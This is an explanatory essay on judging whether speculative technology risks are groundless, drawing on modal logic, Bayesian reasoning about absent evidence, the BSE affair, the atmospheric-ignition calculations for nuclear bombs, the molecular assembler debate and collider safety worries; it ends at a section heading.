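# How to assess whether a speculative technology risk is groundless: far-fetched, unknown or physically impossible

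## What does it mean to call a technological risk groundless?

A technological risk is the chance that something people build, release or switch on will cause harm. Most such risks have a record of past failures that engineers can count, such as car crashes and dam failures. A speculative risk has no such record, because the harm has never happened or the technology does not exist yet, so people must assess it using physics, biology, analogy and judgement. One example is the possibility that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A claim about a risk is groundless when no evidence or argument supports it strongly enough to justify attention. The word describes how well the claim is supported rather than whether it is true, so a groundless claim may still turn out to be true.

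People who dismiss a feared disaster as "far-fetched" rarely say exactly what they mean. They may mean that a law of nature forbids it, that it happens too rarely to matter, that nobody has explained how it would come about, or only that it sounds like the plot of a film. The last is a reaction and proves nothing. The other three are reasons, but each needs a different kind of proof, and much public argument about dangerous technology goes wrong because one side offers proof of one claim and the other side mistakes it for proof of another.

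### What "impossible" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten claims about what cannot be so. For example, nobody can be a married bachelor because of what the words mean, and nothing can travel faster than light because of a law of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour because nobody has built planes that fast, and Fred cannot be the killer because the evidence rules him out. Each claim is true on some reading, but for unrelated reasons, and a speaker can accept a claim in one sense of "cannot" while rejecting the same words in another.

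The bachelor, the light beam and the aeroplane illustrate three kinds of possibility that concern the world. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone can bring it about. It is technically feasible if people could achieve it with means that exist or that an engineer could specify now. Whatever is technically feasible is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but the reverse does not hold. A spacecraft in low orbit covers the distance from London to New York in about twelve minutes, so the traveller's journey is physically possible, but no suitable plane exists. Technical feasibility, unlike physical possibility, changes with the tools available, so an engineer's claim that something can't be done should include the date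 it applies to.

Fred's case concerns knowledge. A danger is epistemically possible when what we know does not rule it out, so it depends on who "we" are. A detective who has checked the alibi can rule Fred out and a newspaper reader cannot, although the facts about Fred are the same for both. Something can therefore be epistemically possible even though it is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of gold with atomic number 78. Gold has atomic number 79, and on a view that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, nothing with a different number could be gold. Yet before chemists established gold's atomic number, nobody had the evidence to rule out 78. Philosophers disagree about whether such cases reveal two separate kinds of necessity, but risk assessment needs only the point that people can be ignorant of what is impossible.

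Under the encyclopedia's definition, something is ruled out if a person's evidence together with *ideal* reasoning would exclude it. In practice, people do not reason ideally, and sometimes the facts needed to exclude a danger are already in the textbooks but nobody has done the calculation. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was an open possibility for them in the everyday sense that they had not yet ruled it out, even if their later calculations were right and no bomb of theirs could ever have caused it.

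"We cannot rule it out" describes what somebody knows. An argument that relies on this alone is a mere possibility argument, and it does not show how likely the danger is, or even whether the laws of nature allow it.

### Five verdicts behind "far-fetched"

With these distinctions in hand, the single complaint that a danger is far-fetched separates into at least five:

1. A well-tested law forbids it. Example: a weapon whose blast overtakes a beam of light.
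2. It can happen, at a known and negligible rate. Example: a supernova close enough to damage life on Earth within the next century.
3. Scientists understand a mechanism, but nobody has built the thing. Example: mirror bacteria, organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses.
4. People can conceive of it, but nobody has worked out a mechanism. Example: a radio transmitter that puts a whole city to sleep.
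5. The description is too vague to assess. Example: the warning that technology will one day "upset the balance of nature".

Someone who dismisses a risk by appealing to a physical law has to show that the law covers the case and that experiments have tested it under the relevant conditions. An appeal to a historical rate requires a count of past events and a reason to think the new technology won't change the rate. If scientists understand the mechanism but nobody has built the technology, there is still time before it could cause harm, and the questions become how hard the remaining steps are and whether anyone is taking them. If there is no known mechanism, it makes sense to look for one when the harm would be large enough to justify the effort. Before anyone can act on a vague warning, it has to be restated to specify the process, who would start it, what harm it would lead to, and what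 we would see if it were under way.

Only some of the five categories make a claim groundless. The claim that a nearby supernova could harm us is well founded, though the risk is very small. A danger with an understood mechanism also has grounds, so an opponent has to dispute its likelihood or timing. The term "groundless" fits best when a physical law forbids the process or the warning is too vague to test. The sleep transmitter is groundless for now, but someone may yet propose a mechanism or find a law that rules one out, so a claim can change category because people have learned more.

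### No evidence for a danger, and evidence against it

Much of the disagreement over dangers with no known mechanism is about the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard attributed it to his colleague Dugald Bell in a dispute over ancient ice sheets. Yet two years later Bell himself treated absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Some geologists thought the sea had once covered the land in question. Bell replied that a sea at that level would have left traces in innumerable places, and since almost none existed, the sea had not been there.

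Bell was right to argue like this, and the reason is a matter of simple probability. If finding a trace would make a hypothesis more likely, failing to find one must make it less likely, at least slightly. How much less depends, as the essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* puts it, on how likely the cause was to produce the observation. Suppose that an assessor gives a danger a probability *p* of being real, that a search would find a trace of a real danger with probability *d*, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

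*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If a danger initially has a 10 per cent probability of being real, and a search that would detect a real danger 95 times in 100 finds nothing, the probability falls to about half of one per cent. If the search would detect a real danger only 5 times in 100, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 9.5 per cent.

Cook (2011) compares the dodo with the coelacanth. Nobody has seen a dodo for three centuries, and everyone rightly concludes that it is extinct. Scientists concluded the same about the coelacanth, a fish known only from fossils and thought to have died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938. People could hardly have missed the dodo, a large flightless bird that lived on one island, but few had looked in the deep water where the coelacanth lives.

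No mirror bacterium has ever harmed anyone, but that is no evidence that they are safe, because nobody has made one. An accident-free record is evidence of safety only to the extent that the technology has been used in conditions where we would have seen the accident if it were possible. Brewer argues that researchers may treat missing evidence as evidence of absence even when they had little hope of finding anything, because doing so prompts them to examine their other assumptions. That seems a good reason to start an inquiry in geology, but it gives us no reason to think a technology is safer.

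### From "not proven" to "false", and from "not excluded" to "likely"

British ministers treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety during the epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that the government first acknowledged in November 1986. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone's *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000* reports that in early 1988 a senior official at the agriculture ministry told colleagues there was no evidence of people catching the disease, "but we cannot say there is no risk". That was accurate, and in May 1990 the government's own expert committee advised that current knowledge did not justify categorically denying a risk to humans. Yet on 7 June the minister in charge assured Parliament of "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe".

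No such evidence existed. The ministry was relying on the absence of known harm to people, mostly from eating sheep. Scrapie, a related disease, is endemic in British sheep, and people had eaten mutton from affected flocks for generations with no sign of harm. This was decent evidence about scrapie. The ministry applied it to BSE on the hypothesis that BSE was scrapie in a new host. Nobody could be sure of that, and experiments had already indicated that after a strain jumps to another species, it becomes unpredictable which species the strain can infect. The absence of known harm from BSE itself meant very little, because people had been eating infected beef for only a few years and diseases of this family take years to appear.

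In 1995 doctors began to find an unusual form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the best-known human illness in the same family as BSE, in exceptionally young patients. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. Controls on the riskiest cattle tissues were in force by the end of 1989, but van Zwanenberg and Millstone show that advisers had told officials that these only reduced exposure. "Beef is safe" could have meant beef under those controls, but the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that some of the reassurances didn't mention them, and so gave the public the impression that the disease could not pass to humans.

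Walter Wagner made a purer form of the alarming mistake. Wagner, a high-school teacher, had sued in a federal court in Honolulu to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. *The Daily Show does CERN* (Banks, 2009) reports that he told a television comedian the machine had a one in two chance of destroying the world. *Mathematical Illiteracy* (Schneier, 2009) gives his reasoning, which was that the disaster will either happen or not happen, "and so the best guess is 1 in 2". He counted the possible outcomes without considering how likely each was, a method that would give every lottery ticket an even chance of winning. John Ellis, the physicist on the programme, replied that nobody with expertise thought there was the slightest danger. He may well have been right, but viewers could not tell from his answer whether the experts' confidence was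 based on a physical law, a known rate or merely the lack of any known mechanism.

European judges have had to avoid both errors. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics from animal feed, for fear that resistant bacteria would pass from livestock to people. Pfizer, the only producer of one of them, challenged the ban. As Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle*, the court's judgment of September 2002 did not require "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but it refused to let an authority act on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The court upheld the ban because the Council had studies that gave some indication of a link. *Case Law* (2024), a digest from the law firm Cuatrecasas, adds that authorities may not insist on proof that there is no risk, since science can practically never supply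 it. The court left most decisions about risks between conjecture and proof to the discretion of the authorities.

### Probability without a track record

The judges also wanted an assessment of "the degree of probability" of harm. Whether that is an unreasonable demand when the harm has never occurred depends on what a probability is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the simplest frequency view, on which a probability is the proportion of cases in a reference class, or chosen set of cases, that have a given feature. This works for dams but badly for anything that happens only once. A fair coin tossed once comes up heads in either all or none of its tosses, and a coin never tossed has no frequency at all. The probability also depends on which class is chosen. A man's chance of living to eighty differs according to whether he is counted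 among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and a new collider could likewise be counted among physics experiments or among machines that reach record energies. The mathematician Richard von Mises accepted that the frequency view doesn't apply to single cases, and held that "probability of death" has no meaning when applied to one person. By his standard, the probability that one particular machine destroys the Earth has no meaning either.

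The other main view treats probability as degree of belief. The statistician Bruno de Finetti measured it by bets. Someone's probability for an event is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays out if the event happens. This measure requires no past cases. Taken literally, it suits catastrophes poorly because the bettor may not survive to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a man who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual fix is to ask what price she considers fair, whether or not she bets.

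Degrees of belief are personal, but they must be consistent with one another. Wagner's rule would give a probability of one half to each of three rival ways for a collider to destroy the Earth, even though at most one can happen. Wagner should then be willing to pay £50 for each of three tickets, one per disaster, that return £100 if that disaster occurs. He would spend £150 and get back at most £100, so he would lose money whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and anyone whose degrees of belief obey the rules of probability is safe from it. Some theorists add that everything possible should have a probability above zero. Under this requirement, a danger that nobody has ruled out gets a positive probability, but it can be arbitrarily small.

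It can also be reasonable to assign some probability to an event that is physically impossible. If an undiscovered law of nature forbids some process, a careful person who does not know the law may still give the process one chance in a thousand of occurring. Her estimate is not a mistake, because it describes the evidence she has.

A person's beliefs can be coherent and still be wild, so the probability she gives a speculative danger may reflect only her mood. Frank Ramsey, who founded this approach in the 1920s, answered this objection by judging habits of inference by how often they lead to true beliefs. Someone who infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow should hold that belief to a degree that matches the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. A person who hears that experts have declared a danger impossible can do something similar. The danger itself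 has no frequency, but she can ask how often such declarations have turned out to be right. She has to choose the reference class carefully, because physicists who cited a well-tested law may have a very different record from engineers who could not see how anyone would build the technology.

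## When does physical law rule a danger out?

An exclusion argument uses a physical law or a measured limit to conclude that a given harmful process cannot occur. This is a very strong claim, because it means the disaster will not happen however careless people are. Anyone making the argument has to identify the process, the quantity it needs (such as energy, mass, speed or rate of reaction), a law or measurement that limits that quantity, and the margin between the limit and the amount that would do harm. They should also state the conditions under which the law has been tested.

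A scare from the 1970s shows how an argument from physical law works and how it can address the wrong process. In *The Jupiter Effect* (1974), John Gribbin and Stephen Plagemann warned that a great earthquake might strike California in 1982, when the planets gathered on one side of the Sun. Suppose the feared process is the planets' direct pull on the Earth's crust. That pull could strain the crust through the tidal force, which is the difference between the pull on the near side of the Earth and the pull on the far side. By the law of gravity, this force grows with a planet's mass and shrinks with the cube of its distance. Venus at its closest therefore raises a tide about one twenty-thousandth as strong as the Moon's, and Jupiter's is weaker still. California withstands the Moon's much stronger tide every day, and astronomers have tested the law of gravity over these distances.

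The calculation is correct, but it does not address the mechanism proposed in the book. Gribbin and Plagemann suggested that the planets would disturb the Sun, that the Sun's activity would then alter the Earth's rotation, and that this change would trigger the fault. Their argument was weak and the earthquake never came, but ruling it out required showing that at least one of these steps could not happen. Exclusion arguments often fail this way, by applying a sound law to a process that nobody proposed.

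An argument from physical law can also fail because someone applies a law outside the conditions in which people have tested it. A chemist in 1890 could have argued that no bomb small enough to carry would ever destroy a city, since an explosive can release only the energy stored in the bonds between its atoms. Every known explosive obeyed that limit, but chemists had tested it only on reactions that leave the atomic nucleus intact. When the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium split, they release as much energy as about 17,000 tonnes of TNT.

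### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists who set out to build that bomb soon had to rule out a much larger disaster. In 1942 about eight of them met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the bomb. One was Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory. In a 1991 interview, published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe recalled that Edward Teller came in one day and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air.

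Most of the air is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. They rarely fuse, because all nuclei carry a positive electric charge and repel one another. In a very hot gas, however, some move fast enough to collide despite the repulsion. Teller worried that a bomb might heat the air enough to start fusion, and that each burning region would then heat the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely".

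Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. The best-known account of the calculation is a classified report, LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Trinity. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that the three compared the rate at which fusion would add energy to hot air with the rate at which the air would lose energy as radiation. If the loss is greater, the air cools and the reaction dies out.

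The energy gained per second, for each nitrogen nucleus, is

*G* = ½ *N* ⟨*σv*⟩ *Q*.

Here *N* is the number of nitrogen nuclei per unit volume, *v* is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and *Q* is the energy that one fusion releases. The cross section *σ* is the target area that one nucleus presents to another, so a larger value means more frequent fusion. The angle brackets denote an average over all speeds at a given temperature, and the half is there because each fusion uses two nuclei.

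Nobody had measured the cross section *σ* for nitrogen, so the three physicists chose values that exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that collided hard enough to touch would fuse, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). That is the yield of the most energetic outcome they thought at all common, in which two nitrogen nuclei become a magnesium nucleus and a fast helium nucleus. For weaker collisions they did the calculation twice, once with *σ* at its full value and once with *σ* reduced according to George Gamow's theory, which gives the small probability that two nuclei will tunnel through their mutual repulsion.

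The air loses energy through its electrons. Fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and electrons that swerve past nuclei give off X-rays (bremsstrahlung, or "braking radiation"). Cold air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The safety factor is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain, so the reaction dies out at any value above 1.

The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, but even with the exaggerated fusion rates its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). To keep a reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius to that temperature, because fast helium nuclei would escape from a smaller sphere before giving up their energy. Heating that much air would take all the energy from the fission of more than a million kilograms of material. The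 Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, and the authors estimated that at most one per cent of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. According to the report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces, a bomb big enough would occupy more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then the reaction would fail, because in so large a fireball the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

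### Why 1.6 was not a narrow escape

The safety factor of 1.6 in LA-602 is small, but it applies at 100 billion degrees, a temperature no bomb could produce, and assumes a fusion rate deliberately set too high. Bethe (1946) published a non-technical version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* five months before LA-602 was finished, using realistic temperatures. He put the air or water around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, partly because a bomb has to heat its own casing and other inert parts as well as its surroundings. At 20 million degrees, about the temperature he gave for the centre of the Sun, the energy loss exceeded the gain from the most likely reactions by a factor of at least 10²⁶. At a million degrees the gap was far wider. The two margins differ so much because nuclei at 100 billion degrees have enough energy to overcome their repulsion, whereas at a million degrees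 practically none do.

Many scientists had written to ask Bethe why, in that case, the Sun burns. He explained that radiation takes a very long time to escape from something as large as the Sun, so the centre stays hot and even an extremely slow reaction can keep it going. A bomb heats only a small volume, and the radiation escapes almost at once.

Bethe also answered the objection that his argument applied physics beyond the range where it had been tested. He agreed that physicists should be very cautious about applying their theories at energies higher than those they had studied, where new phenomena would certainly appear. But nuclei in air heated by a bomb have less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, and Gamow's theory had held up in every test on light nuclei at low energies. The main danger in that range was a resonance, a particular energy at which a reaction becomes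 unusually likely. Bethe allowed for the strongest possible resonance, and his result still fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

Bethe's other evidence came from the stars, which contain all the elements common in air and water. If those elements reacted readily at temperatures up to 20 million degrees, the stars would have used them up or would shine far more brightly. He treated this only as supporting evidence, because astronomers' figures for the temperatures inside stars depended on theory too.

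His conclusion covered only bombs that existed or had been conceived on paper. He thought future designs would probably be safe too, but he insisted on a new calculation before anyone tested one. This limit was sensible because the argument depended on how hot a bomb could make its surroundings, and a new design could change that.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were more guarded. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but conceded a remote chance that some more complicated form of burning might sustain itself. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere around the world. Their argument against one process therefore did not rule out other kinds of harm. They ended by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject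 highly desirable".

That sentence was written after Trinity and refers to a specific weakness, which is that nobody had measured the rate at which nitrogen fuses. LA-602 instead used a value intended to err only on the high side. This premise could be tested directly, and in the early 1950s physicists at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to do so. Wiescher and Langanke report that security rules kept the experimenters from learning why anyone wanted the data. The experiments showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. By then the question had become more pressing, because the new hydrogen bombs released up to a thousand times as much energy as the first atomic bombs. A physicist quoted in Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth’s atmosphere on fire?* says that people in the early test programme did not know how reliable their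 models were, and that in hindsight the models were "pretty good".

The most severe test came in 1975, after Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the fear in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The government asked the Livermore weapons laboratory in California to look again. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), the reply from the laboratory's director, describes a computer calculation with far more pessimistic assumptions than those of 1946. Above the energy at which nitrogen nuclei touch, the physicists assumed that fusion was five times as likely as the size of the nuclei would suggest. For every other reaction they used rates between ten and a thousand times the measured ones. They then simulated the release of 375 megatons in a fraction of a microsecond. The air stopped reacting after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the bomb's energy. For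 the sea they assumed a 500-megaton explosion and more than 100 times the real amount of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. The burning added 0.006 per cent to the explosion's energy. Batzel concluded that it was "completely impossible" for the atmosphere or the sea to sustain such a reaction.

In a 1979 paper, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, also at Livermore, asked what an explosion would need in order to spread. They agreed that neither the real atmosphere nor the real oceans could burn. But an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as ours could burn if a bomb of 20 million megatons set it off. That is 40,000 times the explosion in Batzel's calculation for the sea, which is why Livermore's earlier model did not ignite with even more deuterium. So the failure to ignite at 500 megatons did not by itself show that a bigger bomb would fail too. The exclusion that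 holds for bombs of every size depends on the composition of air and seawater, which no bomb designer can change.

### "Three in a million"

Despite these calculations, people still repeat that the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, accepted a small, known chance of destroying the world. The story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine in 1959. Inside Science quotes her account, in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth had exceeded "approximately three in one million", but it was slightly lower. Dudley cited the number in 1975. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, so the figure has changed even in a careful retelling.

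Bethe replied to Dudley that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He wrote that there had never been a probability of three in a million, because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". In 1991 he added that Compton had gone on worrying about a question the theorists had settled because he had never seen Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one. According to Wiescher and Langanke's summary of Compton's memoir, Compton wrote only that he and Oppenheimer decided in 1942 that more experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe.

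Bethe's version fits the documents better. LA-602 contains a ratio of two energy rates, which can't be converted into a probability such as three in a million. That would have required an estimate of how likely the theory or the calculation was to be wrong, and there is no sign that anyone made one. Compton may well have told Buck what level of risk he would have refused to accept, and she may have mistaken it for a calculated result.

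Yet Bethe had been less definite soon after the war, when Time reported him telling a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea "seems extremely unlikely". The milder phrase need not mean that he doubted the physics, because it described how sure he was, while "impossible" described whether the air could ignite. It is a separate question how much doubt should remain after a calculation like Bethe's, given that experts sometimes make mistakes.

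### What people cannot do yet

In the case of the burning atmosphere, the question was how nature would respond to something people were about to do. Often the doubt is whether anyone could build the dangerous thing at all, and then "impossible" can mean little more than "beyond us". The physicist Michio Kaku tried to separate these meanings in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008) by sorting the inventions of science fiction into three classes. Class I impossibilities, such as invisibility and teleportation, are out of reach today but break no known law, and Kaku thinks some form of them might arrive within a century or two. Class II impossibilities, such as time machines, lie at the edge of what physicists understand, and if they can exist at all, they may be thousands or millions of years away. Class III impossibilities contradict known laws. Kaku finds very few, and his examples are perpetual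 motion machines and seeing the future.

Only Class III gives grounds for ruling a danger out. In this report's terms, a Class I invention is physically possible but not technically feasible, so someone who fears it can be wrong only about when it will come or what it will do. Kaku defines Class II partly by ignorance of the physical laws and partly by a guess at the date, which are separate matters. Physicists could discover that the laws forbid time machines, or that the laws allow them and the engineering is easier than anyone thought. Putting a technology in Class II means that nobody has yet found a physical limit that would rule it out, and the estimated date adds almost nothing to the risk assessment.

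David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid can be achieved, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if people could never bring about some transformation of matter, whatever they knew, their failure would be a testable regularity in nature. That regularity would need an explanation, and the explanation would be a law of nature that forbids the transformation.

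Deutsch applies his principle to tasks with a stated amount of time and resources, which answers the objection that many things physical law allows would take too long or need too much. Physical law may forbid moving a mountain by next Tuesday even if it allows moving it within a century. This makes the principle easier to defend but less useful for predicting what will happen. A critic can accept the principle and still hold that physical law forbids building a certain machine with any amount of time and resources humanity will ever have.

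Complexity poses a harder problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which living things use twenty standard kinds, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of 100 amino acids. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no conceivable search could try every chain. A designer who wants a protein with some unusual property therefore needs knowledge that shortens the search. Such knowledge often exists, but some problems may have no short cut, in which case the principle holds only if "forbidden by the laws of nature" also covers whatever is too complicated to find. Physics textbooks don't list those prohibitions, and nobody could recognise one in advance.

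Deutsch's principle is still a useful reply to someone who says "it can't be done" but can't name a physical law that forbids it. The principle does not show that the thing will be done, or done soon, because it covers only what people could do with the right knowledge, not how they would get that knowledge. It also does not show that a feared machine would be dangerous, because preventing the harm would also be achievable with the right knowledge, unless a physical law forbade it.

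### The quarrel over molecular machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed the assembler, a molecule-sized device that would build objects by holding reactive molecules precisely in position so that they bond where the designer wants. Drexler thought assemblers could make almost anything, including more assemblers. The chemist Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines could never exist.

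Smalley calculated that a single assembler placing a billion atoms every second would need about 19 million years to make 30 grams of a product. To be useful, assemblers would have to copy themselves in vast numbers, and Smalley raised two objections to that. He called the first "fat fingers". In a chemical reaction, he wrote, between five and fifteen atoms near the site all move together, so an assembler would need fingers to control every one of them. Those fingers would themselves be made of atoms, and they would not all fit in a space about a nanometre wide. The second objection, "sticky fingers", was that an atom would often cling to the finger carrying it, so the assembler could not release it in the right place. He called both problems fundamental and said that neither could be avoided.

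Smalley's argument is structured like one that rules a danger out. He identified a process, placing atoms one at a time, and the quantities that limit it, the size of atoms and how strongly they stick. But he did not show by what margin the process would fail, because he did not calculate how many fingers a given reaction needs, or how strongly an atom would cling to a particular tool compared with the object being built.

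Drexler and several colleagues replied later in 2001, and he and Smalley argued again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler said that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. A tool would hold one reactive molecule at its tip and press it against the workpiece, and chemical forces would arrange the neighbouring atoms, as they do in any reaction. If the molecule binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool, it stays on the workpiece when the tool withdraws. Drexler also pointed to the ribosome, the structure in every living cell that builds proteins by joining amino acids in an order set by a genetic message. The ribosome is an existence proof, a real object that shows that a kind of thing is physically possible.

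Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but noted that they do it in water. A machine based on them could make the materials of living things, but he asked how it could make steel or a silicon crystal. He also asked what chemistry Drexler would use without water, because pushing two molecules together does not make them react as intended. Drexler answered that his machines would use rigid tools and no liquid, and cited the calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992).

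Drexler and Smalley were each right that the other had claimed too much. Smalley's argument about fingers rules out a machine with a separate manipulator for every atom, but nobody had proposed one. In 1999 Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and bond it to a single iron atom on a cold silver surface, so one tip can sometimes carry a molecule and release it on target. But that experiment is very far from a factory, and the ribosome shows only that a molecular machine can build proteins. Proving that one design is possible or impossible does not prove the same of every design. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds, error rates and range of products that such manufacturing might reach. Drexler's assembler is therefore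 a machine that no known law forbids but that nobody knows how to build.

An argument can rule out every design only if its premise holds for every design. The argument against perpetual motion meets this requirement because conservation of energy applies to any arrangement of wheels, weights and magnets. An examiner who receives drawings of a wheel that turns for ever and drives a mill does not need to find the faulty part to know that it won't work. Smalley's argument assumed that an assembler would have to work in a particular way, so Drexler could avoid it by describing one that worked differently.

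### How quickly could replicators eat the world?

Smalley also wanted to calm a public fear. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had imagined a replicator that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion copies, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if the chemicals did not run out first. Replicators that could feed on ordinary plants and animals might therefore turn the living world into copies of themselves, a danger that became known as the "grey goo" problem. Smalley argued that if assemblers were impossible, nobody needed to worry about it.

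Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher who shared Drexler's belief in assemblers, published a paper in 2000 on the limits to what he called global ecophagy, or the eating of the environment. He assumed that someone had built such replicators and asked how much energy they would use. He estimated that taking apart living matter and rebuilding it as machinery would use about 100 million joules per kilogram, and that energy would end up as heat. Replicators that worked fast would therefore warm the planet noticeably. If they worked slowly enough to keep the warming to about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish.

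The result follows from a rough calculation. All the living matter on Earth has a dry mass of about 10¹⁵ kilograms, so converting it would release about 10²³ joules. Spread over 20 months and the whole surface of the planet, that is nearly 4 watts per square metre, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would add. Freitas concluded that people who watched for the heat would have time to respond.

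Freitas's argument limits how fast grey goo could cause a disaster, but doesn't rule it out. The limit matters because Drexler's example was frightening for its speed: everything would be over in two days. It also covers far more designs than Smalley's objections did, since any replicator, with or without fingers, has to get rid of its waste heat. But the figure of 100 million joules per kilogram is an estimate based on the designs Freitas could foresee, and the time is proportional to it. Replicators that needed only a tenth as much energy could finish in two months with the same warming.

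Molecular manufacturing would not require such replicators either. Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued in 2004 that a factory could make its products with molecular tools fixed in place, which could no more run wild than the machines in a car plant. Grey goo would then require someone to deliberately design a machine that could find its own raw materials and energy outdoors. That makes an accident much less likely, but it doesn't protect against someone who wants to cause the disaster.

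## How can natural events show that an experiment is safe?

Bethe could rule out a burning atmosphere because the physics involved was well tested. Particle colliders are harder to judge this way, because physicists build them to reach conditions in which their theories might fail. Physicists can still use natural events to estimate how large the risk could be. If events very like the experiment have occurred many times without disaster, the experiment is unlikely to cause one. Counting these events gives an upper limit on the risk, called a natural-event bound. This method doesn't require a complete theory of the feared process, but it does require good evidence that the natural events and the experiment are alike. Most of the serious argument about collider safety has been about how alike they are.

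### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

A collider accelerates two beams of particles and smashes them together head-on. Most of the worry about colliders concerned two machines. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which Walter Wagner sued to stop, collides mostly protons at much higher energies. Critics feared three outcomes from the collisions.

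The most extreme scenario is vacuum decay. Physicists think of empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, much as water can be liquid or ice, and the state around us may not be the one with the lowest energy. In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) asked whether an accelerator could trigger a change to a lower-energy state. The change would begin in a tiny bubble. If the energy released inside it exceeded the energy needed to form its wall, the bubble would expand at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

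The second fear concerns strangelets. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks, which are heavier. Some theorists suspect that such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a positive charge would be harmless, because it would gather electrons around itself and behave like an unusual atom. One with a negative charge would attract and absorb nuclei. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how it might then sink to the centre of the Earth and keep growing until only a ball about 100 metres in radius remained.

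The third fear is a black hole that stays in the Earth and slowly consumes it. In Einstein's theory, gravity between two colliding particles is far too weak to make one. But in some speculative theories, space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances, so the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Nearly all physicists expect these to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking predicted, and they could be dangerous only if they didn't evaporate.

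The strangelet scare started with a reply meant to reassure. In 1999 Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* about the risk that RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven, would create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the collider disputes, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that RHIC could not credibly make one, but he also mentioned strangelets and compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.

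### Counting collisions

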